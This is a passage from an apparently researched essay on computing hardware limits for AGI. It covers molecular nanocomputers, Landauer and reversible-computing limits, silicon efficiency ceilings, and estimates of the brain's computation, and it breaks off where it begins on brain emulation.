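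An instruction is one step of a program, such as adding two numbers, fetching a number from memory, comparing two values or jumping to another part of the program. A simple processor without floating-point circuits can need tens of instructions, perhaps a hundred, for one floating-point multiplication. Other processors do many multiplications with a single instruction. Freitas treats 10^9 operations a second as about a gigaflop, which in effect assumes one FLOP per instruction.

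The H100 gives some idea of how high the number could go. It has about 80 billion transistors, or 20 billion gates at four transistors each. At its peak it does about 550,000 16-bit operations per clock cycle, which is nearly 30 per million gates. If Drexler's million-gate processor devoted the same share of its gates to arithmetic, it might do 30 FLOP per cycle. A cubic centimetre could supply anything from 10^19 to 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, depending on what its designers wanted it to do. One FLOP per instruction is a reasonable working assumption and gives a figure near the middle of that range (in powers of ten).

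On that assumption, a cubic centimetre would match the $50 billion zettaflop machine, with its million H100-equivalents, but would draw 100 kilowatts instead of 1.6 gigawatts. About 31 cubic centimetres would match the world's stock of AI chips in mid-2026.

### Links and rotary joints

*Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2018) replaces sliding rods with stiff bars and hinges. Four bars hinged into a parallelogram can lean to one side, representing 1, or stand upright, representing 0. A "lock" joins two parallelograms with a connecting bar. When one leans, the connecting bar tilts and jams the other, so they can't both lean at once.

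The second mechanism, a "balance", is a bar with a hinge at each end and one in the middle, like an old pair of scales. Each end connects to a lock. The input data jam one of the locks, and then a clock pushes on the middle of the bar. Only the free end can move, so the push travels along the path that the data left open. Merkle and colleagues show how to make a NAND gate and an eight-bit adder from locks and balances. A chain of four cells driven by four overlapping clock signals can store one bit. Every part stays connected, so the machine needs no clutches, springs or gears.

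In the molecular version, the bars are carbon nanotubes and the hinges are single chemical bonds. Simulations of an isolated hinge give a friction loss of about 2.4 × 10^-27 joules each time it turns, at 100 million turns a second. A whole lock loses about ten times as much. The figure usually quoted for this design is about 10^21 operations per second per watt, or 10^-21 joules per operation, which is enough energy for about 40,000 lock movements. Multiplying two 64-bit floating-point numbers takes nearly 3,000 one-bit additions, so this allows about 14 lock movements for each addition. The quoted figure is plausible if friction is the only loss.

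But 10^-21 joules is only about a third of the energy needed to erase one bit. To reach this efficiency, the computer would have to do an entire multiplication without erasing a single bit, using reversible logic, in which the inputs can always be worked out from the outputs. Merkle and colleagues say this, and add that the clock would have to recover the energy it puts in and that closely packed hinges might have more friction than an isolated hinge does in simulation.

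The lock is also large. Theirs has 120,695 atoms and takes up about 6,000 cubic nanometres, nearly 400 times the volume of Drexler's gate. A cubic centimetre filled with locks would do about 4 × 10^20 operations a second, so the gain is almost entirely in energy:

| | Rod logic | Links and joints |
|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | 1 GHz | 100 MHz |
| Volume of a gate or lock | 16 nm³ | 6,000 nm³ |
| Operations per second per watt | 10^16 | 10^21 |
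| Operations per second in a cubic centimetre | 10^21 | 4 × 10^20 |
| Heat from that cubic centimetre | 100,000 W | 0.4 W |

The figures in the last column omit the space needed for memory and the clock, so the real output would be lower. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas reports Merkle's suggestion that nearly reversible operation could cut rod logic's energy per instruction at least a hundredfold. Rod logic, too, would compute more with less heat, but output from the cubic centimetre would rise only about tenfold, because the processors would then fill all the available space.

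### Electronic alternatives

Other researchers thought that electronics would reach the molecular scale first. Montemerlo, Love and colleagues (1996), in *Technologies and Designs for Electronic Nanocomputers*, a review for the research organisation MITRE, compared mechanical, chemical, quantum and electronic proposals. They judged that electronic nanocomputers could hold up to 10,000 times as many components as the smallest microcomputers of the day, and favoured them because the industry had half a century of experience with electronics. They accepted that Drexler had made a strong theoretical case for mechanical computers, but thought the engineering lagged behind. They thought a step-by-step plan for making something simple, such as a four-bit machine, would help most.

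Montemerlo and colleagues also expected ordinary transistors to stop being useful once their smallest features shrank below 100 nanometres. Chip makers passed that size in the early 2000s and have kept shrinking the features since. A Pentium of the mid-1990s had roughly 3 million transistors on one to three square centimetres, while the H100 has 80 billion on about eight square centimetres. Conventional chips have become a few thousand times denser, which is most of the gain Montemerlo and colleagues expected from replacing such chips.

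According to *Wires, switches, and wiring* (Heath, 2000), an electronic machine that discards information as it computes, as ordinary chips do, should in principle be able to perform 10^18 bit operations per second per watt. If a 16-bit multiplication takes roughly a thousand bit operations, that is about 10^15 FLOP/s per watt, a tenth of Drexler's figure but more than a thousand times New Carlisle's.

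### Why people expected such hardware to be cheap

A single machine placing atoms one at a time would be hopelessly slow. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Freitas and Merkle, quotes a description of molecular assemblers in which a million arm movements a second is considered slow. A cubic centimetre of diamond contains about 1.8 × 10^23 atoms, so one arm placing a million atoms a second would need more than five billion years to build it.

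The proposed solution is self-replication. Suppose a fabricator consists of a billion atoms and places a million a second. It can copy itself in 1,000 seconds, so after 50 doublings, or about 14 hours, there are 10^15 fabricators. Together they could place the atoms for the cubic centimetre in about three minutes. Globus and colleagues point out that redwood trees and whales grow this way.

The fabricators need not copy themselves individually. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes Drexler's scheme, in which a factory contains many specialised devices that cannot reproduce alone but can together make every device in the factory. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) works out a similar factory, in which machines join the products of many small fabricators into larger and larger blocks. Phoenix concluded that the factory should be able to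 duplicate itself.

If such a factory worked, the price of its products would hardly matter. A solid cubic centimetre of diamond weighs 3.5 grams and would cost $3.50 at $1,000 per kilogram. Globus and colleagues cite that figure as a crude aerospace rule, though they consider the rule's absolute costs suspect. Even at a million times that price, the cube would cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the equivalent H100s.

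Electricity would then be the main expense. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, 100 kilowatts costs about $70,000 a year. At 40% utilisation and one FLOP per instruction, a dollar of electricity would buy about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 300,000 times as much as a dollar spent renting chips. A billion dollars of electricity used over a year would buy 1.8 × 10^32 FLOP, using 1.4 gigawatts and about 14 litres of hardware.

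These prices assume that the factory can make all of its own parts. As Yudkowsky noted in his 2008 essay, a machine might make 90% or 99% of itself and still need an expensive computer chip from outside. If bought parts make up 1% of the original cost, replication can lower the price by at most a factor of 100. The factory also needs pure raw materials, energy and instructions, as the passage in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* acknowledges, and someone has to pay for the research that produces the first factory. There is no good estimate of that research cost, which could easily exceed all the other costs combined.

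### Objections and replies

The most basic doubt concerns chemistry. One of the 2008 commenters objected that you cannot bond any atom to any other and expect something useful. Drexler did not assume that you could, and *Nanosystems* has a chapter on mechanosynthesis, in which a machine holds reactive molecules in position and makes them react. The chapter works through specific reactions for building diamond-like structures. Globus and colleagues also cite living cells, which already make products from molecular instructions and copy themselves. But cells work in water with soft, flexible molecules, while Drexler's computer requires stiff parts with nearly every atom in the right place. Cells are therefore good evidence that molecular machines can replicate, but much weaker evidence that anyone can manufacture rod logic. Drexler's plan starts with softer materials in solution and moves to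 diamond-like ones in stages, each of which could fail.

Yudkowsky made a narrower criticism: he found Drexler's assumptions properly conservative except in debugging, where Drexler assumes that a broken part "fails visibly, immediately, and without side effects". Real machines often keep running and give wrong answers. *Nanosystems* and Phoenix both deal with errors, radiation damage and redundancy, but spare parts help only if the machine can detect which part has failed. Running every calculation on three processors and taking a majority vote would catch many silent faults, but would reduce usable computing power by about half an order of magnitude. It would not catch a design mistake, since all three processors would share it.

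Connecting the processors may be a bigger problem for AI. Mechanical signals travel at roughly the speed of sound in diamond, about 10^4 metres a second. A signal crosses one of Drexler's processors in 40 picoseconds but takes a microsecond, or a thousand clock cycles, to cross the cubic centimetre. Designers could use electrical or optical links for the longer distances, but these would take more space and energy. They would still have to divide the work among more than a trillion processors, each with only 10,000 bits in its own registers. There is room for much more memory, since Freitas puts register storage at about 10^7 bits per cubic micrometre. At that density, all 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1, at 16 bits each, would fit in a cube less than a tenth of a millimetre across. Moving the data quickly enough would be harder, and 40% utilisation could prove very optimistic.

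The commenter who rejected FLOPS also argued that chips would keep shrinking whether or not molecular manufacturing arrived, and that software was the real obstacle. The first claim has held up well, but a working AI data centre is still about 16,000 times less energy-efficient than Drexler's design. If the efficiency of leading chips keeps doubling every 2.7 years, the gap will close in about 38 years. On software, the commenter pointed out that IBM's Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, already matched average estimates of the brain's computing power. Roadrunner did about 10^15 operations a second, roughly what one H100 does now with lower-precision numbers, and nobody knew how to make it think. This objection concerns what general intelligence requires, so a reliable estimate of how much computing hardware could supply would not answer it.

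### What people have built

Researchers have made a few parts that resemble pieces of these designs. Freitas describes how a team at IBM in Zurich pushed an array of football-shaped carbon molecules back and forth in 1996, like beads on an abacus. That year, another group made a mechanical latch about 50 nanometres across and operated it with the tip of a microscope. These are single devices or short rows of them, but a processor needs about a million gates that work together.

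Larger mechanical logic is easier to make. Merkle and colleagues designed a demonstration model using 3D-printed parts and pegboard. They calculated that existing methods for making tiny machines could fit the equivalent of 2,200 transistors on a square of silicon 2.8 centimetres wide, about as many as Intel put in its first microprocessor in 1971. They wrote that nobody had yet built a working computer to their design. *Material Logic*, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report on a project to make mechanical logic gates, lists joining the gates into circuits and getting data in and out as problems still to solve.

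More recent work on the molecular versions is still theoretical. *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits* (2022) modelled them on a computer. Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023) came out of a workshop where specialists were still proposing basic designs for the manufacturing equipment, including a "molecular printer" that would put molecular blocks in place one by one. In 2026 the AI industry still runs on silicon chips, and no one sells rod logic.

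## Physical limits on energy, heat and density

A machine's claimed speed can be checked before the machine is built, because any machine needs energy and has to get rid of heat. Dividing the claimed operations per second by the machine's power gives operations per joule, which physics limits. This check works equally well for rod logic and for next year's chips.

### The least energy needed to erase a bit

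At the level of atoms, the laws of physics are reversible. The exact state of a closed system in principle determines every earlier state, so information cannot vanish. When a computer resets a bit to 0, whatever it was before, the old value has to leave a trace somewhere. Lloyd (2000) explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that the trace ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

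The amount of heat follows from counting states. Before the reset the bit could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. The computer and its surroundings together cannot lose possible states, so the surroundings must at least double theirs. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant k (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) times the natural logarithm of the number of states, so doubling the number adds k ln 2. At temperature T, that much entropy requires heat of kT ln 2:

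kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

One joule is therefore enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits at 300 kelvin (27 °C), a bound called the Landauer limit. Rolf Landauer of IBM published the argument in 1961, and *Back to the Future* (2018) says it follows directly from well-tested physics. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) cites several experimental tests, including one on a single atom. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, the physicist Jess Riedel mentions some dispute about whether the assumptions hold in the real world. He adds that in rare settings another conserved quantity, such as angular momentum, can take the place of energy, which is unlikely to help a data centre.

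The minimum energy for erasing a bit falls with temperature, but the energy needed for refrigeration at least cancels the saving. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that uses about five times the minimum energy at −269 °C, where the minimum is about a seventieth of its room-temperature value. A refrigerator has to pump the heat back up to room temperature, and even a perfect one needs about 71 joules of work for each joule it removes. That brings the total to about five times the room-temperature minimum, and real refrigerators need more work.

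### Why a FLOP takes many erasures

An H100 running at 700 watts uses 7 × 10^-13 joules for each 16-bit operation, about 240 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. This comparison exaggerates the waste, because each operation erases many bits. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), most processors discard as much as one bit per gate in every clock cycle. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so an output of 0 doesn't show which of the three it received.

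*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors. The count grows roughly as the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors, or 1,200 gates at four transistors each. If every gate erases a bit, one multiplication uses at least 3.4 × 10^-18 joules, and a joule is enough for at most 3 × 10^17 FLOP.

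The multiplication itself doesn't require that many erasures. The online essay *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* counts only the inputs, which the computer erases at the end. Two 16-bit numbers contain 32 bits, which would allow about 10^19 FLOP per joule if the gates inside the multiplier erased nothing.

The H100 also has far more circuitry than a bare multiplier. Ho and colleagues calculate that it has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. If a tenth of them switch, which is typical, each FLOP takes about 15,000 switches. Each switch would then use roughly 16,000 times the Landauer limit.

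### Computing without erasing

A NOT gate erases no information, since you can work out its input from its output. Engineers can make AND reversible too by keeping the inputs. In the Toffoli gate, two bits pass through unchanged and a third flips only if both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible steps are enough for any computation.

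Such a computer accumulates intermediate results that it can't discard. Freitas describes a solution called a retractile cascade. The machine computes the answer while keeping every intermediate result, copies the answer into a separate register, and then runs the calculation backwards until only the original inputs remain. It only has to erase enough bits to make room for the answer. The energy that moved the parts goes back into a battery or flywheel.

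Drexler's rod logic uses this method, which Freitas says cuts the loss per gate from about 0.7 kT to 0.003 kT. If each of the million gates in Drexler's benchmark processor erased a bit every cycle, the processor would execute only 3.5 × 10^14 instructions per joule, about a thirtieth of the published 10^16. A cubic centimetre with 10^5 watts of cooling would then execute 3.5 × 10^19 instructions a second instead of 10^21. The 10^21 operations per joule quoted for links and rotary joints depends entirely on reversibility. Heath's figure for electronic nanocomputers, 10^18 bit operations per joule, does not, because it allows each operation about 350 times the Landauer limit.

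### What reversible computing costs

Reversible machines save energy by running slowly. In the hinges that Merkle and colleagues designed, friction is proportional to speed, so halving the speed halves the energy lost per operation. Suppose a machine has N parts, each doing f operations a second and losing cf joules per operation, where c is a constant. The machine does Nf operations a second and uses cNf² watts. With the power fixed at P, its speed is therefore

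operations per second = √(NP/c)

A hundred times as many parts give only ten times the speed on the same power. Other designs lose more energy when they run fast. *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits* predicts that in mechanical logic with springs and heavy moving parts, the energy lost per cycle rises faster than the square of the clock speed.

The same formula shows how far a design scales. Earley (2020) points out in *Engines of Parsimony* that all heat must eventually leave through a computer's outer surface. The power it can use therefore grows with surface area A, while the number of parts can grow with volume V. As a result, a reversible computer's speed grows as √(AV), while an irreversible computer's grows only as A. Making a sphere a thousand times wider multiplies its volume by 10^9, but its speed by only 10^6 if it is irreversible and about 3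 × 10^7 if it is reversible. Multiplying an estimate for one cubic centimetre by the volume of a building therefore gives far too high a figure. If surface cooling is the limit, a cubic metre of Drexler's hardware does at most 10^26 instructions a second, a tenth of what its volume suggests. The bits that its registers erase would reduce this further.

Errors also add to the energy a reversible computer needs. An ordinary gate resets its output to a clean 0 or 1 each time, which removes small disturbances, while a reversible machine lets them build up. Fredkin and Toffoli imagined a computer made of frictionless billiard balls, powered only by their initial motion. Bennett calculated that the gravitational effect of turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would be enough to randomise the balls' paths within a few hundred collisions. Correcting an error means erasing the information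 about it, which takes kT ln 2 or more of energy per bit. If one operation in a million goes wrong, correction adds at least a millionth of the Landauer limit to the average energy per operation. That is a small addition, but a high error rate would destroy reversible computing's energy advantage. *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (2022) proves that any computer in thermal contact with its surroundings, even a reversible one, must produce some heat.

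*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) casts doubt on whether any of this will be practical. Superconducting reversible circuits had used less energy per operation than the Landauer limit, but apparently could not be scaled up to useful sizes. In ordinary chips, 30% to 60% of the energy goes into wires and the amplifiers along them, which already carry information without erasing it. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* gives more grounds for optimism, reporting that ideas from reversible computing already save some energy in real processors. Earley and the company Vaire Computing are now working on chips that recycle energy, but a large saving on an AI workload would be much stronger evidence of practicality than anything so far.

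### The limit for one kilogram of matter

Quantum mechanics also limits speed. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram computer, which has 9 × 10^16 joules of energy by E = mc², and found a maximum of 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

To reach that speed, the computer would have to turn all its mass into energy and control the resulting plasma at a temperature near a billion degrees. Even with one error per 10 billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's total output. Lloyd did not intend this as a design. At that speed, 10^41 operations would take a fifth of a nanosecond, so the limit rules out nothing anyone would propose and is useless for planning.

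Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10^40 operations a second, assuming that most of its atomic nuclei each store a bit. If every operation erased a bit, heat would limit such a machine long before quantum mechanics did, because the kilogram would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, more than 160 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

### How much further silicon chips can improve

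Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient chips could become if they kept working as they do now, with nearly all the energy of each switch turning into heat. They added two losses:

transistor loss = energy per switch × switches per FLOP

wire loss = capacitance per metre × length × wires per FLOP × voltage²

They assume that an ideal transistor uses 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch, which is 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, because a bit held in place by much less energy would often flip by accident. (The paper gives the limit as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is kT without the ln 2, but the difference is small compared with the width of the range.) They also assume 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation and wire voltages of 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

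Drawing values at random from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit FLOP per joule. The work grows as the square of the number of bits, so the equivalent at 16 bits is 16 times lower, or 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12, so efficiency could improve about 200-fold. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, so a ceiling from 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency would be unsurprising.

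If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, a 200-fold gain takes about 21 years from the H100's release in 2022, so the trend would end in the early 2040s. The zettaflop machine that needs 1.6 gigawatts today would still need about 8 megawatts. If the trend could continue for three decades from today, the machine would need only 600 kilowatts.

Chip makers are still getting closer to the ceiling. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that IBM has demonstrated a process up to 70% more energy-efficient than the 2-nanometre one it announced in 2021, and expects it to reach the market in as little as five years. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a tenth of the way to a 200-fold improvement. The long-run trend would have given a 3.6-fold improvement in five years, but it also includes gains from better chip design.

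The ceiling also limits how cheap computing can become. Even if chips were free, a dollar of electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour would buy at most 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP on silicon. That is about 22,000 times what a dollar of rented computing buys now, so ordinary budgets are still far from this limit.

### The dispute over wires

Moving data can take more energy than calculating with it. According to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, the arithmetic of a 16-bit operation takes about 1.5 × 10^-13 joules, sending one bit across a chip takes 6 × 10^-13, and fetching one bit from main memory takes 5 × 10^-12. If physics set a high minimum on the energy needed to send data through wires, better transistors would help little.

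In the online essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that a Landauer-like limit applies to sending bits along wires. He treats a wire as a chain of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which must use a Landauer-like amount of energy to pass a bit to the next. This gives 10^-14 to 10^-13 joules per bit per millimetre, which agrees well with real chips. Cannell concludes that graphics chips are only one or two orders of magnitude from their practical limits.

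His critics replied that moving a bit doesn't erase it. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Steven Byrnes, in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, considers the agreement with real chips a coincidence. Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, and chip designers use the same voltage on the wires, although about 0.7 millivolts would carry a signal above the noise. The loss grows as the square of the voltage, so chips lose roughly a million times more energy in their wires than they need to.

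An entrant in a prize contest on Cannell's essay tested Cannell's minimum by calculating the loss in a commercial coaxial cable, as Ege Erdil, one of Ho's co-authors, had suggested. The result was about 5 × 10^-17 joules per bit per millimetre, 200 times below the minimum. The contest's organiser, who had been sympathetic to Cannell, wrote in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that the tile model "seems likely invalid".

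The cable is a counterexample to the proposed law, but it is far thicker than a wire on a chip, so it doesn't show that anyone can make efficient wires that small. Cannell also replied to critics that his limits were for conventional, irreversible computers. Byrnes knows of several possible fixes, including tiny voltage converters and switches that work at a millivolt, but doubts they will reach commercial chips soon. An estimator can therefore expect wires in silicon chips to keep using a lot of energy for years, but has no physical reason to rule out a nanocomputer because of them.

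### The power needed for 10^41 operations

The evolution anchor, an estimate of all the nervous-system computation in evolutionary history, is about 10^41 FLOP. Doing that many in a year requires

10^41 FLOP ÷ (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 3.2 × 10^33 FLOP/s

The power is this rate divided by the FLOP per joule. In the table, each nanocomputer instruction counts as one FLOP, and every operation is assumed to be useful. For comparison, the Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, and the world uses about 3.5 × 10^12 watts of electricity on average.

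| Hardware | FLOP per joule | Power in watts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, chip only | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2.3 × 10^21 | 13,000 times the sunlight |
| Silicon at its estimated ceiling | 2.9 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^19 | 60 times the sunlight |
| Rod logic | 10^16 | 3.2 × 10^17 | nearly twice the sunlight |
| Ordinary gates at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10^17 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 3,000 times world electricity use |
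| Links and rotary joints | 10^21 | 3.2 × 10^12 | about world electricity use |

Chips newer than the H100 are a few times more efficient, too small a gain to matter at this scale. Even a perfectly efficient computer built from ordinary gates, each erasing a bit, would need thousands of times the world's electricity. Doing 10^41 operations on Earth in a year would therefore require reversible computing.

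For rod logic, getting rid of the heat would be as hard as finding the power. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount. Rod logic would add 3.2 × 10^17 watts, nearly quadrupling the total the Earth must radiate. Because radiation rises as the fourth power of temperature, the planet would have to become almost 100 °C hotter.

Energy can therefore rule out a project that looks affordable judged by hardware price alone. The rod logic for this job would fill about 3 million cubic metres and, at the $1,000 per kilogram that Globus and colleagues cite, would cost about $11 trillion. A rich country might conceivably pay that over many years. But no one could generate the electricity needed, which at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour would cost 20,000 times as much as the hardware, or nearly 2,000 times the world's yearly economic output.

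Running a computation over a longer time lowers the power it needs but not the total energy, unless the machine is reversible and becomes more efficient as it slows down. At 10^16 FLOP per joule, 10^41 operations take 10^25 joules, which a one-gigawatt supply would take about 300 million years to deliver. At 10^21 FLOP per joule, the same supply would still need about 3,000 years.

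## Estimating the need from the human brain

The human brain does everything an AGI would have to do, so people estimating how much computing power AGI needs often start by asking how many operations per second a computer would need to match the brain. Published estimates range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts' survey *Brain performance in FLOPS*.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the most careful attempt to narrow this range, consulting more than 30 experts on behalf of Open Philanthropy. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he asks what rate of computation would be sufficient to perform any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software and enough memory. He compares this to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs when only one similar bridge exists. Counting the bricks in the old bridge shows how many are enough,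 but a better design might need far fewer.

### Counting spikes at synapses

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a neuron's output fibre to junctions called synapses, where it makes other neurons more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith argues that a model can leave out most of what happens inside a cell as long as it reproduces the signals the cell sends. He divides the cost into three parts:

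FLOP/s = standard signalling + learning + other signalling

Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, which is Carlsmith's own summary, gives the numbers for standard signalling:

(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) = 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second

(10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per arrival) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

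In the simplest model, an arriving spike adds the strength of the synapse to a running total in the receiving neuron, which takes about one FLOP. The factor of 100 allows for complications. Computing when each neuron fires takes another 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, for 10^11 neurons at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s each. The top of this range is roughly enough for the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the currents flowing through a neuron's membrane and takes about 1.2 million FLOP per simulated second. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to think that much detail unnecessary.

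Carlsmith is less sure about learning, which includes the gradual strengthening and weakening of synapses. Many of these changes are slow compared with spikes, so the same amount of computing may cover them. The brain also signals in other ways, such as through local electric fields and chemicals that spread between cells. Carlsmith thinks these matter but add little to the total, because they are mostly slower, less precise or less common than spikes.

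These estimates could be too low or too high. Some neurons in an owl's hearing system detect differences in timing of less than ten microseconds, and if the whole brain needed such precision, matching it would take much more computation. Researchers also trained a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron, and it was so large that imitating a whole brain this way might take 10^21 FLOP/s. On the other hand, neurons are noisy and often redundant, and evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch. Carlsmith finds these reasons for a lower figure more convincing.

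### Estimates from vision, energy and communication

Another method starts with a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's job of detecting edges and motion takes about 10^9 calculations a second. The whole brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so it would need 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion, and estimates based on neural networks that predict its output more fully are higher, at 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina and 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain.

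Carlsmith made a similar calculation for the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts images into categories, uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second. Suppose that this task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's neurons, and that truly human-level recognition would take 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2 does. Then:

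10^10 FLOP/s × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s

The result is only as good as the two assumptions, which Carlsmith calls "very made-up".

The brain's energy use suggests an upper limit on the computing power needed to match it. At body temperature, the Landauer limit allows the brain's 20 watts to erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. A computer using the same power could do that many FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit, or about 10^19 with multipliers like today's. Matching the brain could take more, because the brain may not do anything like a FLOP and could in principle compute without erasing bits. Still, several experts Carlsmith spoke to were confident that the true requirement is far below this upper limit.

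Carlsmith's remaining method estimates the brain's computation from its communication. AI Impacts treated each spike crossing a synapse as a message and compared the brain's message rate with that of eight supercomputers. Those machines perform 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every message per second they can handle. If the brain has the same ratio, it performs about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but AI Impacts did not investigate whether the ratio is the same.

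Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10%. Researchers still use his 10^15 figure, as Shiller (2026) does in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*. Other estimates are higher. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, which it describes as a deliberately rough yardstick, and *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) uses a more detailed model to estimate between 8.6 × 10^16 and 1.7 × 10^18. A single H100 running at its peak rate would match Carlsmith's figure.

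### Why Kurzweil's figure is higher and Byrnes's lower

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil assumed in 1999 that each synapse handles 200 transactions a second, because it takes about five milliseconds to reset. With 10^14 synapses, this comes to 2 × 10^16 transactions a second. The reset time sets a synapse's maximum rate, whereas Carlsmith uses the average rate at which spikes arrive, which is 200 to 2,000 times lower. Merkle and Freitas, who later designed nanocomputers, had each assumed ten spikes a second in their early estimates of the brain.

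Steven Byrnes, who also criticized Cannell's argument about wires, argued in 2023 that even Carlsmith's figure is too high and that 10^14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound. He prefers the low ends of Carlsmith's ranges, which are about 10^14 synapses, about 0.1 spikes a second, and one FLOP each time a spike reaches a synapse. He chooses the low synapse count because many neurons have far fewer synapses than the well-studied cells of the cortex. Multiplying the three values gives 10^13 FLOP/s.

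Byrnes also thinks that copying neurons is a wasteful way to do what they do. An accurate physical model of a transistor has dozens of adjustable parameters, but someone who only wants to reproduce a chip's calculations can treat each transistor as a switch. Someone who only wants to multiply two numbers can multiply them directly, without simulating a pocket calculator. Similarly, Byrnes divides his estimate by perhaps another 100, assuming that programmers understand the brain's learning method and write it directly for silicon. He admits that he does not justify that number. He gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer from early 2023 would be enough.

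One reader objected that a graphics chip reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies dense tables of numbers. The brain is sparse, because each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others and few neurons fire at any moment. Carlsmith's method counts only the synapses that receive a spike, but a chip working through a dense table would also multiply all the zeros. The reader estimated that a dense version of the brain's wiring would have 10^15 entries, which the chip would have to process 100 times a second. That would take 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

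A program that skipped the zeros would do far less arithmetic, but it would have to fetch scattered numbers from memory. At one byte per operation, 10^14 operations a second would require fetching 10^14 bytes a second, which would use the full memory bandwidth of 30 H100s and leave their arithmetic units almost idle. Storing 10^14 synapses at one byte each would fill the memory of about 1,250 H100s.

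Byrnes replied that nobody has to copy the brain's wiring. If the brain represents an idea by a scattered set of active neurons, a programmer could give the idea a serial number instead. He also thinks the brain's knowledge would compress to much less than its synapse count suggests. He first estimated no more than about 10 gigabytes, then raised the upper limit to 100 gigabytes after considering people with extraordinary memories.

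The objection is strong against a plan to simulate neurons on graphics chips and much weaker against Byrnes's redesigned program, but the redesign requires knowing what the neurons are doing. His estimate of 10^14 is for AGI that researchers already know how to build and have spent several years making more efficient. If the estimate is much too low, he thinks the most likely reason is that researchers will miss an important principle of intelligence and make up for it with scale, which is roughly what brute force means. The estimate is therefore not reliable for a plan to build AGI without understanding intelligence.

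### What it would take to simulate a brain

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a brain as well as its behaviour. The computing power required depends on how much biological detail the model must include, which nobody knows. AI Impacts reports three estimates that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made in 2008. Simulating a network of spiking neurons would take 10^18 FLOP/s, adding the detailed electrical behaviour of each cell would take 10^22, and adding its chemistry would take 10^25. They also estimated that simulating the random behaviour of single molecules would take 10^43.

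*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists how much computation several common neuron models require. The last column below shows these figures multiplied by the brain's 86 billion neurons, taking "a few hundred" as 300 and assuming that a neuron with five compartments requires five times as much computation as a neuron with one.

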